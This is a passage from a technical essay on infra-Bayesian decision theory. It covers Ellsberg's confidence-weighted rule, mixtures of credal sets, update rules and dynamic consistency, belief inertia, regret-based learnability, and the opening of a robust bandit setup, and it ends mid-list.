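This ignorance makes the agent more careful because it lowers the value of the bets but not of the safe act. Giving a weight to the earlier hypothesis that anything could happen had no such effect, because it lowered the value of every act equally.

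Ellsberg proposed a rule of this form to explain people's choices. He assumed that a person has a best estimate of the probabilities, as well as a set of other distributions that still seem reasonable. An act's score is

$$\rho \cdot \text{est} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{min},$$

where "est" is its expected value under the best estimate, "min" is its lowest expected value over the reasonable set, and $\rho$ is the person's confidence in the estimate. This is the contaminated prior with $\varepsilon = 1-\rho$, except that the minimum covers only the reasonable distributions.

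He based the rule on the "restricted Bayes solution" that the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann published in 1952, and credited them with the ideas of a best estimate and a measure of confidence in it. He also pointed to a related but more general principle that Leonid Hurwicz described in 1951, which lacked those two ideas.

Ellsberg applied the rule to his urn with $\rho = 1/4$, a prize of 6 and a best estimate that the three colours are equally common. The bet on red scores 2, and a bet on one of the other colours scores 0.5. Adding the remaining colour to each bet raises the scores to 2.5 and 4 respectively. The rule therefore matches the usual pattern, in which people prefer the known odds both times.

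Unlike pure maximin, the rule also lets a person give up some safety for a better estimate. Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred red after he took one red ball out of the urn, but he expected them to switch if the odds on red got bad enough. Someone who follows maximin and considers every split of the other balls reasonable never switches, because the urn might hold no black balls. Someone who follows the rule with $\rho = 1/4$ and an even split as the best estimate switches to black once fewer than one ball in nine is red.

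The rule also limits the influence of the lone dissenting forecaster. The ticket on rain was worth 0.74 on average and 0.2 in the worst case, so with $\rho = 0.8$ it scores $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.632$. The dissenter lowers the price from 0.74 to 0.632, rather than all the way to 0.2.

Ellsberg anticipated the objection that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. He replied that people who know their estimate rests on little evidence can reasonably want to know how much they might lose, especially when the stakes are high. This seems a fair description of what careful people want, but it doesn't determine $\rho$. Ellsberg treated both $\rho$ and the set of reasonable distributions as subjective. He also noted that the rule favours familiar strategies over new ones, because people usually know the odds of what they already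 do. He thought some would see this as an advantage and others as a fault.

### A weighted prior over sets

The usual infra-Bayesian agent extends the contaminated prior to many hypotheses. It has a weighted prior, and each hypothesis in that prior can be a credal set. Since the distributions may depend on the agent's policy $\pi$, hypothesis $i$ provides a set $\Psi_i(\pi)$ for each policy. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

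$$\sum_i w_i \min_{P \in \Psi_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

In the earlier sequence of bits, the agent can't model the source of the odd bits. Suppose someone offers it a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1. Under one hypothesis the odd bits can be anything, so the ticket is worth 0. Under another, each odd bit is 1 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, so the ticket is worth 0.8. If the second hypothesis has a weight of 0.3, the ticket is worth 0.24 and the agent declines. It buys once the weight is above 0.5625. (The next section explains how observations change the weights.) Under a plain union of the two hypotheses, the ticket would be worth 0 and the agent would never buy it, however plausible the second hypothesis seemed.

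With this arrangement, a single very pessimistic hypothesis therefore doesn't make the agent give up, and each hypothesis can still leave part of the world unspecified. But the agent again needs weights on its hypotheses, which the union was supposed to avoid.

### Why weight hypotheses that are all incomplete?

Readers raised this problem in the comments on Gelb's August 2025 essay on credal sets. One found it strange to have three levels of mixture, with weights over sets of distributions. If a hypothesis is a set because the agent can't assign probabilities to its members, and the truth is not among the agent's complete hypotheses, what could justify assigning probabilities to the sets?

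Kosoy answered that a partial hypothesis can be true even if every complete hypothesis on the list is false. For example, "the even bits come from a fair coin" may be true although it leaves the odd bits unspecified. She suggested that an agent could start with an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, then replace each precise hypothesis with a manageable set that contains it. The set, which she calls a coarsening, would get the same weight as the hypothesis it replaces.

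We can check what this construction guarantees. If the set $\Psi_i$ contains the precise hypothesis $P_i$, its lowest expected value can't be above the expected value under $P_i$. Therefore

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{P \in \Psi_i} \mathbb{E}_P[f] \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[f].$$

The agent can't compute a policy's value under the ideal prior, but it can calculate a lower bound on that value. The bound may be far too low, however, and the policy with the highest bound may not be the best policy under the ideal prior.

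Kosoy's construction also clarifies what the weights mean, because it assigns them to precise hypotheses that exclude one another. If two of these differ only in the odd bits, they can share a coarsening, which then gets both their weights. The weights can't be the probabilities that the partial hypotheses are true, because several of those can be true at once. For example, "the even bits are fair" and "the odd bits are all 0" are compatible, so their probabilities could add up to more than one. But someone who doubts that any prior fits the real world will doubt the ideal prior too, so the construction mainly helps people who already accept that an ideal reasoner would have one.

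Her other answer doesn't require the weights to be beliefs. For each hypothesis, define the agent's regret as the gap between the highest lower expectation any policy could achieve under that hypothesis and the lower expectation of the agent's own policy. An agent usually needs more data to learn a complex hypothesis, so it can't keep its regret equally low for hypotheses of unlimited complexity. Weights let it care less about regret under the complex ones. Since regret is never negative, an agent with a weighted average regret of $R$ has a regret of at most

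$$R_i \le \frac{R}{w_i}$$

under hypothesis $i$. If the average is 0.01 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight 0.1 has a regret of at most 0.1. For a hypothesis with weight 0.001 the formula gives 10, which is no protection at all. On this reading, the weights are priorities that the designer can defend by what they guarantee. Kosoy also pointed out that nobody has to use the weighted average, since her own papers prove bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class.

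The agent can also be ambiguous about the weights themselves. Kosoy calls this an *infraprior*, and one commenter had expected infra-Bayesians to use it from the start. The agent has a set $C$ of possible weightings and values an act at

$$\min_{w \in C} \sum_i w_i\, h_i(f).$$

If $C$ contains one weighting, this is a classical mixture, and if it contains all of them, it is a Knightian mixture. The earlier ticket on rain was worth 0.2 under one partial hypothesis and 0.6 under another. If the weight on the first hypothesis can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the ticket is worth $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$, which is between its value of 0.2 in the union and 0.4 in the equal-weight average. For a contaminated prior, $C$ contains every weighting of the form $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon q$, where $q$ can be any weighting.

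Another commenter, Pathak, suggested using a credal set of weightings over complete environments. The agent would try to keep its expected regret, measured against the best policy for each environment, low under the least favourable weighting. This too has average regret and worst-case regret as special cases. A reply objected that the proposal doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. If every environment on the list makes the odd bits independent fair flips, then every weighting values a ticket on an odd bit at 0.5. Ambiguity about the weights isn't enough to allow for odd bits that behave differently, so the agent needs ambiguity inside its hypotheses.

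An infraprior can limit the effect of a hopeless hypothesis such as the meteor. Suppose the agent allows the meteor any weight from 0 to 0.05 and keeps the other weights in fixed proportion. The least favourable weight is 0.05 for every act, so the agent ranks acts as if the meteor had that weight. If the agent allows any weight up to 1, every act is worth 0 again.

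## What happens to each mixture when evidence arrives?

Evidence changes a classical mixture through its weights. Suppose an agent facing the two-hypothesis bet gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and a witness then reports that A is true. The witness makes this report with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the evidence (its *likelihood*), which here produces 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing both by their total makes them sum to one again, so A now has a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The bet on A rises in value from 0.5 to 0.8, and the bet on B falls to 0.2, below the safe act. In general, after evidence $L$ the new weights are

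$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(L)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(L)}.$$

An agent that updates in this way has no reason to abandon a plan it made earlier. Let a plan pay $f$ if $L$ happens and $g$ if it doesn't. Its expected value is

$$P(L)\,\mathbb{E}_P[f \mid L] + P(\text{not } L)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g \mid \text{not } L].$$

Two plans that differ only in $f$ have the same second term, so the comparison between them depends only on $\mathbb{E}_P[f \mid L]$, which is what the agent calculates after seeing $L$. This agreement between plans and later choices is called *dynamic consistency*. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, regard it as the main justification for Bayes' rule, because no other way of revising a single probability distribution has it.

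A lower expectation doesn't split into two terms like this. The worst member of a union for a whole plan depends on how well the plan does in both branches, but only one branch remains after the evidence arrives.

### Conditioning every member of a union

The simplest way to update a union is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and keep all the results. Often this works well. An agent whose probabilities for A run from 0.35 to 0.65 refuses both bets, but after the witness's report its range runs from about 0.68 to 0.88 and it bets on A. (A range from 0 to 1 would stay as it was, which is a problem for learning.)

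*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives this procedure from axioms. One axiom is that once an event has happened, the agent's preferences don't depend on what its acts would have yielded if it hadn't. This axiom causes problems when combined with maximin.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, X, and separately tosses a coin of unknown bias, Y. You see neither result. You can take either a safe payment of 0.4 or a ticket that pays 1 if X landed heads. The ticket is worth 0.5 whatever the bias of Y, so you choose it.

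Before you collect it, someone truthfully tells you that the two coins landed the same way up. If Y lands heads with probability $q$, then both coins land heads with probability $\tfrac12 q$ and both land tails with probability $\tfrac12(1-q)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{X heads} \mid \text{same}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q)} = q.$$

You know nothing about $q$, so your probability for heads has spread from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The ticket is now worth 0 to you, and you take the 0.4 instead. If you had heard that the coins landed on different sides, the probability would have been $1-q$, which also runs from 0 to 1. You could therefore have predicted that you would give up the ticket whatever you heard.

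Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied when this happens and what follows from it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, pointed out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. In the example, you would do better to pay up to 0.1 not to hear about the coins. This can't happen to a Bayesian, because their present probability is a weighted average of the probabilities they might have after the news, so it can't be higher than all of them. With a uniform prior over $q$, the probability of heads stays at 0.5.

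The wide range makes sense as a description of the evidence. If Y is strongly biased, a match is good evidence that X landed on the side Y favours, but you don't know which side that is. This doesn't explain why you should give up the ticket. Before you heard anything, you knew that keeping it whatever you heard was worth 0.5 under every value of $q$, while switching whatever you heard was worth 0.4.

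In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two possible remedies: changing the update rule and restricting which sets of probabilities a reasonable agent may start with. Infra-Bayesians change the rule, while many economists restrict the sets.

### Broken plans in Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn shows the problem more clearly. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose that after a ball is drawn, the agent learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is, the agent gets a fixed payment that it knows in advance.

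These are the earlier pairs of bets in a new form. If the fixed payment is 0, the agent plans to bet on red, because red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0. If the payment is 1, the choice is between "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3, and "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions every member of its set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3, for the urn with no yellow balls, to 1, for the urn with no black ones. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so the agent bets on red, whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent has switched from a plan that guaranteed 2/3 to one that guaranteed 1/3.

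This can happen even when the agent is less ignorant. Hanany and Klibanoff use the same kind of urn with a much narrower set, in which black, in the colours used here, has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Before the draw, the agent prefers "black or yellow", which has a probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow", which has a probability of at least 7/12. After conditioning, red has a probability of at least 4/9 and black of at least 3/7, so the agent again drops its plan and bets on red.

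Another rule, *maximum likelihood*, keeps only the members that gave the observed event the highest probability, and then conditions them on that event. In the urn with the full range, only the composition with no yellow balls survives. Black then has a probability of 2/3, so the agent always bets on black. The agent therefore keeps the plan when yellow pays 1 and breaks it when yellow pays 0.

Hanany and Klibanoff explain why no rule of this kind can succeed. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations offer the same bets on the same balls. An agent that considers only what can still happen must make the same choice in both, but it had planned to choose differently. The agent therefore has to give up the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn, break one of its plans, or let the payment for yellow affect its choice even after yellow is ruled out.

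### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesian agents still take the payment into account after the evidence arrives. Suppose the agent has seen $L$ and would have received $g$ otherwise. It now prefers $f$ to $f'$ if, before seeing the evidence, it would have preferred the plan "$f$ if $L$, otherwise $g$" to the plan "$f'$ if $L$, otherwise $g$".

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who gave maximin its axioms, set out several update rules for agents without a unique prior, including maximum likelihood, in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered a rule equivalent to hers, but described it as a set of orderings over policies. She and Appel contributed a way to apply the update directly to the set of hypotheses, and connected it with the theory of agents that learn from rewards.

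Their version uses the scale and the offset that an a-measure adds to a probability distribution. An a-measure $(\lambda\mu, b)$ consists of a distribution $\mu$ multiplied by a scale $\lambda$, together with a constant $b$, and it assigns a payoff function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. An ordinary distribution has scale 1 and offset 0. Let $L$ also stand for the function that equals 1 where the observed event holds and 0 elsewhere. Aryal and colleagues write the main part of the update as

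$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The agent first removes from each member the probability of everything outside the observed event. It doesn't scale up what is left, so a member that assigned the event a low probability now has a small total. The agent then adds the excluded branch's contribution to the expected payoff under each member to that member's offset.

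In the urn example, the agent needs only the two extreme compositions. If there are no black balls, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, 0 and 2/3. If there are no yellow balls, they are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it removes the yellow outcome from each distribution. The first keeps 1/3 on red, and 2/3 of the yellow payment moves into the offset. The second doesn't change, because it gives yellow zero probability. Each sum in the table shows the value from the remaining branch first, then the offset.

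| Yellow payment | Bet | Urn with no black balls | Urn with no yellow balls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Black | 0 + 0 | 2/3 + 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Red | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 | 2/3 |

These are the same guarantees the agent calculated before the draw, so it bets on red in the first case and on black in the second. With a yellow payment of $y$ between 0 and 1, red still guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees $\tfrac23 y$. The agent switches to black when $y$ is above 0.5.

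The guarantees have to match. After the update, the value of $f$ under one member is the part of its expected payoff that comes from $L$ plus the part that came from outside $L$, which together make up the value of the whole plan. Taking the minimum over members then gives the plan's original lower expectation. I.e., for a set $\Psi$ the agent now calculates

$$V(f) = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \Big( \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lf + (1-L)g] + b \Big).$$

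The rule also prevents dilation from doing damage. Suppose you hear that the coins match, and you would have kept the ticket if they hadn't. If Y always lands tails, a match means that X landed tails, so the ticket earns nothing in this branch, but the offset is 0.5 because the ticket would have earned 0.5 in expectation from the other branch. If Y always lands heads, the ticket earns 0.5 in expectation from this branch and the offset is 0. The ticket is worth 0.5 either way, so you keep it rather than switch to the safe payment of 0.4. Switching would guarantee only 0.2, because if Y always lands heads, you receive the payment with probability 1/2 and the offset adds nothing.

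Finally, the agent renormalises the whole set. It subtracts a constant and divides by another, chosen so that an act that pays 0 throughout the observed event has a value of 0 and one that pays 1 throughout has a value of 1:

$$\text{new value of } f = \frac{V(f) - V(0)}{V(1) - V(0)}.$$

Every act gets the same treatment, so the ranking doesn't change. For a single distribution, the offset cancels and the formula reduces to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f \mid L]$, which is Bayes' rule. For a larger set, the agent must not renormalise each member separately. In the urn with a yellow payment of 0, all the offsets are 0, and scaling each member up to a total of 1 would turn the update back into conditioning each member separately.

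The main step also takes little computation because it is linear and so creates no new corners. Aryal and colleagues had their agent update only the corners it already stored.

### Why mixtures gain new weights and unions don't

The same formula shows what happens to a classical mixture of sets. Write $V_i(f)$ for the value of $f$ under hypothesis $i$ after the main step, before renormalisation, and let

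$$S_i = V_i(1) - V_i(0).$$

This is the difference that the best and worst possible results within $L$ would make to the agent's guarantee under hypothesis $i$. Let $u_i(f) = (V_i(f) - V_i(0))/S_i$ be the renormalised value under that hypothesis alone. Since the value of a mixture is the weighted sum of the separate values, the updated mixture assigns $f$ the value

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i V_i(f) - \sum_i w_i V_i(0)}{\sum_j w_j S_j} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i S_i}{\sum_j w_j S_j}\; u_i(f).$$

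The result is again a classical mixture, and $S_i$ takes the place of the likelihood. If hypothesis $i$ is a single distribution, $S_i$ is the probability it assigned to $L$, and the weights change by Bayes' rule.

If a hypothesis is a set, $S_i$ also depends on the payoffs outside $L$. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.5 to facing Ellsberg's urn and 0.5 to facing an urn with equal numbers of the three colours, then learns that the ball isn't yellow. For the second urn, $S_i$ is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. For Ellsberg's urn, it is 1/3 if yellow pays 0 and 1 if yellow pays 1. The weight on Ellsberg's urn therefore falls to 1/3 if yellow pays 0 and rises to 0.6 if yellow pays 1, even though the evidence is the same. The weights reflect both how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence and how much the agent's remaining choice matters under that hypothesis.

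If nothing the agent does from now on makes any difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has $S_i = 0$, so it drops out of the mixture. For example, if the agent sees a meteor coming that it can't survive or affect under one hypothesis, it acts on the others.

For a union, the value after the main step is $\min_i V_i(f)$. The agent renormalises this minimum once, using the same two constants for every hypothesis, so the updated union still has no weights.

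A refuted hypothesis can therefore still affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent with a union of A and B learns, before it acts, that A is true. Under B this observation had probability 0, so B now has a scale of 0 and keeps only an offset, equal to what the agent would have earned on learning that B was true. If the agent would have bet on B in that case, the offset is 1. B then never lowers the minimum, so the agent values the bet on A at 1 and the safe act at 0.4. If it would have taken the safe act instead, the offset is 0.4. The bet on A is then worth the smaller of 1 and 0.4, so it ties with the safe act, although the agent knows that the bet will win.

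If the agent could not have earned anything under B, every act ties at 0 and the renormalisation divides by zero. Appel and Kosoy compare this to a Bayesian conditioning on an event with probability 0. The agent can break such ties by discarding dominated acts, as before, which here leaves only the bet on A. The problem doesn't arise in a classical mixture, because B would have $S_i = 0$ and drop out. This is another reason to give weights to hypotheses that the evidence might refute completely.

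### Caring about what can no longer happen

The infra-Bayesian update makes present choices depend on payments that the agent can no longer receive. The agent bets on black because yellow would have paid 1, even though it knows that the ball isn't yellow.

The best argument for accepting this is that an agent that breaks its plans can do worse by its own standards, ending up with a lower guarantee than it could have had. It may even be willing to pay to avoid information. If it keeps its plans, free information never hurts it, because it can always plan to ignore what it learns. Appel and Kosoy also had counterfactual mugging in mind, where an agent that stops caring about tails once it has seen heads won't pay, and so forgoes the reward after tails.

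But keeping the plan can look strange. Suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, where yellow would have paid 0, and can now choose between a bet on red and a certain 0.9. The plan of taking the 0.9 guarantees only 0.3, because in an urn with no black balls the agent would collect it a third of the time. The plan of betting on red guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore turns down a certain 0.9 for a bet that might have only a 1/3 chance of paying 1. An agent that conditioned each member separately would take the 0.9.

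The problem comes partly from maximin, which ranked the two plans this way before the draw, and the update only preserves that ranking. Still, the worst case for the certain payment is an urn in which the agent would rarely have had the chance to take it, and the agent now has that chance. An agent that chose its plan in advance can at least defend keeping to it on the grounds that it has the better guarantee. But if the offer came as a surprise, there was no plan, and it is hard to see why the agent should act as if there had been one.

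The agent also has to know $g$, which means remembering or reconstructing what it would have done in each branch that didn't happen. A mistake in $g$ affects its current choices. In the urn, if it remembered a yellow payment of 0.4 as 0.6, it would bet on the wrong colour.

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent follows its plan without needing offsets. It conditions only some of the members, depending on the plan it chose and the alternatives it had. In their version of the urn, if yellow pays 0, the agent can keep only the members that make red at least as likely as black. If yellow pays 1, it can keep only those that make black at least as likely as red. The agent ends up with an ordinary set of distributions and still makes the choice it planned.

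This method protects the chosen plan but not the whole ranking of alternatives. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if, after updating, the agent must apply maximin to an ordinary set of distributions with the same utilities, no update rule can always preserve the ranking of all available acts that agree outside the observed event. The infra-Bayesian update does preserve this ranking. It can do this because the members of the updated set carry different offsets and totals, so the set need not be equivalent to any ordinary set of distributions.

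Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better version removes the tension with ambiguity. In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a rule under which an agent considers only payoffs within the observed event and can reason backwards from its last choice. Such an agent may care when uncertainty is resolved, even if the news doesn't help it decide anything. For example, it might value the contents of an envelope more or less if the opening is delayed.

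### Rectangular sets

The other remedy keeps member-by-member conditioning but restricts the sets. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) requires the set to be *rectangular*. An agent can build a distribution by choosing any probabilities that the set allows for the next observation and then, for each possible observation, any conditional distribution that the set allows after it. These choices can come from different members of the set. A rectangular set contains every distribution built this way.

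They consider an agent that applies maximin after every observation and takes into account only what can still happen. They prove that, under some further standard axioms, this agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions every member of the set on what it observes. The worst case for a whole plan then consists of the worst case in each branch, so the agent can work backwards from its last choice without remembering anything about branches the evidence has ruled out.

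To meet this condition, an agent whose set is not rectangular must add members to it. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, their product, which is the probability of red, is always 1/3. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, and the agent no longer knows that a third of the balls are red.

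With this larger set, "red or yellow" guarantees 1/3 and "black or yellow" guarantees 0. The agent therefore plans to bet on red whatever yellow pays, and it keeps to that plan. But it no longer has the usual preference for "black or yellow", the bet whose odds it originally knew. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal with a narrower range for black, from 1/6 to 1/2, and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in settings like this one.

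A rectangular set does no better with the two coins. It allows one bias for Y if the coins match and another if they don't, so the probability that X landed heads ranges from 0 to 1 before you hear anything. You therefore don't want the ticket in the first place and never have to give it up. The set allows an unknown quantity to depend on a result that can't affect it, as with the raffle organiser who sees the coin before choosing how to pay.

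Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn first. If it will first learn whether the ball is red, the original set for Ellsberg's urn is already rectangular. The probability of red is 1/3 in every member, and after "not red" any split between black and yellow is possible, so no distributions need to be added.

Epstein and Schneider argue that in much of economics and finance, people form their beliefs one step at a time, which makes rectangular sets the natural choice. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period, and the agent knows only a range for the probability that it goes up. They add that the set an agent uses for decisions may be larger than the set of laws it considers possible, because the decision set includes the effects of reasoning backwards.

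Despite that distinction, the extra members can lower a bet's worst-case expected value. Suppose the probability of going up is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket pays 1 if the next two moves are in opposite directions. If the agent knows that a single fixed probability governs both moves, the ticket's expected value is at least $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A rectangular set lets the second probability depend on the first move, so the chance of a reversal can be as low as 0.4 after either move, and the worst-case expected value falls to 0.4.

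## Can an agent that keeps ambiguity still learn?

Conditioning every member of a set on the evidence doesn't always narrow the set. Suppose an agent allows every possible prior over the bias of a coin. It can take 0.4 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Its probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, so the ticket's lower expectation is 0 and the agent takes the 0.4. It then sees 1,000 heads in a row and conditions every prior on them, but the lower expectation is still 0. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

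Some of the priors in the set rule out learning. For example, an agent that is certain the bias is 0.01 will give heads a probability of 0.01 on the next toss, however many heads it has seen. If the set also includes distributions that don't assume a fixed bias, then under some of them seeing a head lowers the probability of another. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a prior on which two tosses almost always land on different sides. Each toss has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, but once the agent has seen a head, its probability for another can fall to 0.02 or lower.

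Removing these priors is not enough. Bradley also describes a family of priors that do learn. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, they give the next head a probability of

$$\frac{\gamma\lambda + h}{\lambda + n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability of heads before any tosses, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the agent holds to it. With enough tosses, the probability given by any one of these priors approaches the true chance. But Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, points out that the set of all of them still gives every value between 0 and 1, whatever the evidence. This is because, after any number of tosses, some priors in the set have barely changed. For example, after 1,000 heads, the prior with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ still gives the next head a probability of only about 0.011.

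Peter Walley's remedy was to fix $\lambda$ and let only $\gamma$ vary. The range then runs from $h/(\lambda+n)$ to $(\lambda+h)/(\lambda+n)$. Its width is $\lambda/(\lambda+n)$, which shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows. With $\lambda = 2$, the agent's probabilities change as follows.

| Tosses so far | Lowest probability of heads | Highest probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
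| 70 heads in 100 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

This agent starts out as cautious as the agent that allowed every prior, but it would take the ticket after two heads in a row. With $\lambda = 20$, its range after 7 heads in 10 tosses would still be 0.23 to 0.9. Bradley suggests that $\lambda$, which controls how quickly someone jumps to conclusions, is a matter of taste.

The contaminated prior also avoids inertia. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.8 on a uniform prior over the bias and 0.2 on total ignorance about it. Its probability that the coin favours heads starts between 0.4 and 0.6. After five heads in a row, that probability is between 0.94 and 0.99.

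In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that such remedies undermine a popular argument for using sets of priors. According to that argument, an agent should include exactly the probability functions compatible with its evidence, because any narrower choice would be arbitrary. But an agent with no evidence can't rule out the stubborn priors. Its initial set must therefore include almost every probability function, and inertia then affects nearly all of its beliefs. The agent can avoid this only by excluding some priors for reasons other than evidence, which Vallinder thinks greatly weakens the case for sets over a single prior.

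Knowing more at the start may not help an agent learn. Vallinder discusses a coin drawn from an urn where every coin of bias $\alpha$ has a partner of bias $1-\alpha$. Every prior that respects this symmetry gives the first toss a probability of exactly 0.5. But after one head or a thousand, the probability of another ranges from 0.5, if the prior puts all its weight on a fair coin, to 1, if it puts all its weight on coins with two identical sides.

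Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make people's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. These objections are strong against someone who wants evidence alone to determine the set. They matter less to a designer who picks the set for the guarantees it lets an agent make, but the designer still has to show that the agent can learn.

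### Two places for ambiguity

An infra-Bayesian agent with a weighted prior over credal sets can be uncertain both about which hypothesis is true and about what happens within it. Evidence can settle only the first kind of uncertainty.

Consider two agents that both put a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. One treats each fixed bias in that range as a separate hypothesis. The other has a single hypothesis, under which the chance can take a new value in the range before every toss. They see 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. The agent with many hypotheses can now discard most of them and expect a chance close to 0.6. The agent with one hypothesis still values a ticket on heads at 0.4, because its hypothesis allows the chance to drop at any moment. (Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a problem of this kind, where there was nothing to learn.)

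If the second agent also considered the hypothesis that the chance always stays between 0.55 and 0.65, it could come to rely on that hypothesis. It would then be learning which of its hypotheses it can use, while each stayed as ambiguous as before.

Separating the hypotheses doesn't help if the agent then judges each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and before each toss the agent bets on heads or tails for a prize of 1. If it bets with the majority of past tosses, it will soon earn about 0.9 per toss on average if the coin is biased. If it bets at random, it will average 0.5 whichever coin it has. Both policies average 0.5 under the fair coin, which is the worst case for each, so maximin over the union is indifferent between them. If keeping a record of the tosses reduced its earnings even slightly, the agent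 would prefer not to learn.

### Learning measured hypothesis by hypothesis

Infra-Bayesians avoid this problem by measuring the agent's regret under each hypothesis separately. As before, the benchmark is the best value an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis was true. In the coin example, the random policy has a regret of 0 under the fair coin but 0.4 under each biased coin, so it hasn't learned.

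A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each discount factor $\delta$ below 1 so that the policies' regret under every hypothesis in the class approaches 0 as $\delta$ approaches 1. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\delta^t$ as much as an immediate one, so a larger $\delta$ means a more patient agent. The rewards are scaled so that their total stays between fixed limits.

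Some classes aren't learnable. Suppose an agent must bet on A or B on its first move and keep that bet forever. It can't find out which hypothesis is true before it commits, so no policy has low regret under both.

If a list of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that gives each one a positive weight will learn the list by maximising its weighted average of lower expectations. Since the list is learnable, some policies have an average regret $R$ that approaches 0. The agent's policy has the lowest average regret, because the benchmarks don't depend on what the agent does, so its average regret also approaches 0. By the earlier bound $R_i \le R/w_i$, so does its regret under each hypothesis.

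This is a modest notion of success, because an agent can meet the benchmark and still do worse than the best result achievable in the actual world. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, arm 1 of a slot machine pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, and arm 2 pays exactly 0.5 on average. An agent that knows this can guarantee an average of 0.5 by playing arm 2. If arm 1 actually pays 0.9 every time, the agent has no regret, even though it earns 0.4 less per round than it would have on arm 1.

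The benchmark rises if the agent also considers stronger hypotheses that happen to be true. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several partial hypotheses can be true at once. A learner with low regret under all of them must earn at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the list includes the true hypothesis that arm 1 pays between 0.8 and 0.9, the agent has to earn about 0.8 per round and can no longer settle for arm 2.

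The same reasoning applies to the bit sequence whose odd bits the agent couldn't model. An agent that considered only the hypothesis "the odd bits can be anything" would never buy a ticket on them for 0.45, even if they were always 1. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.8, and can learn the two together. If this second hypothesis is true, the agent must eventually make a profit of about 0.35 per ticket.

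### The robust bandit game

The simplest setting with proven learning rates is a version of the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. Later papers call these problems *robust bandits*.

The learner knows a class $H$ of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes to every arm $x$. An adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ from the class, and the two then play $T$ rounds. Each round has four steps:

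1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
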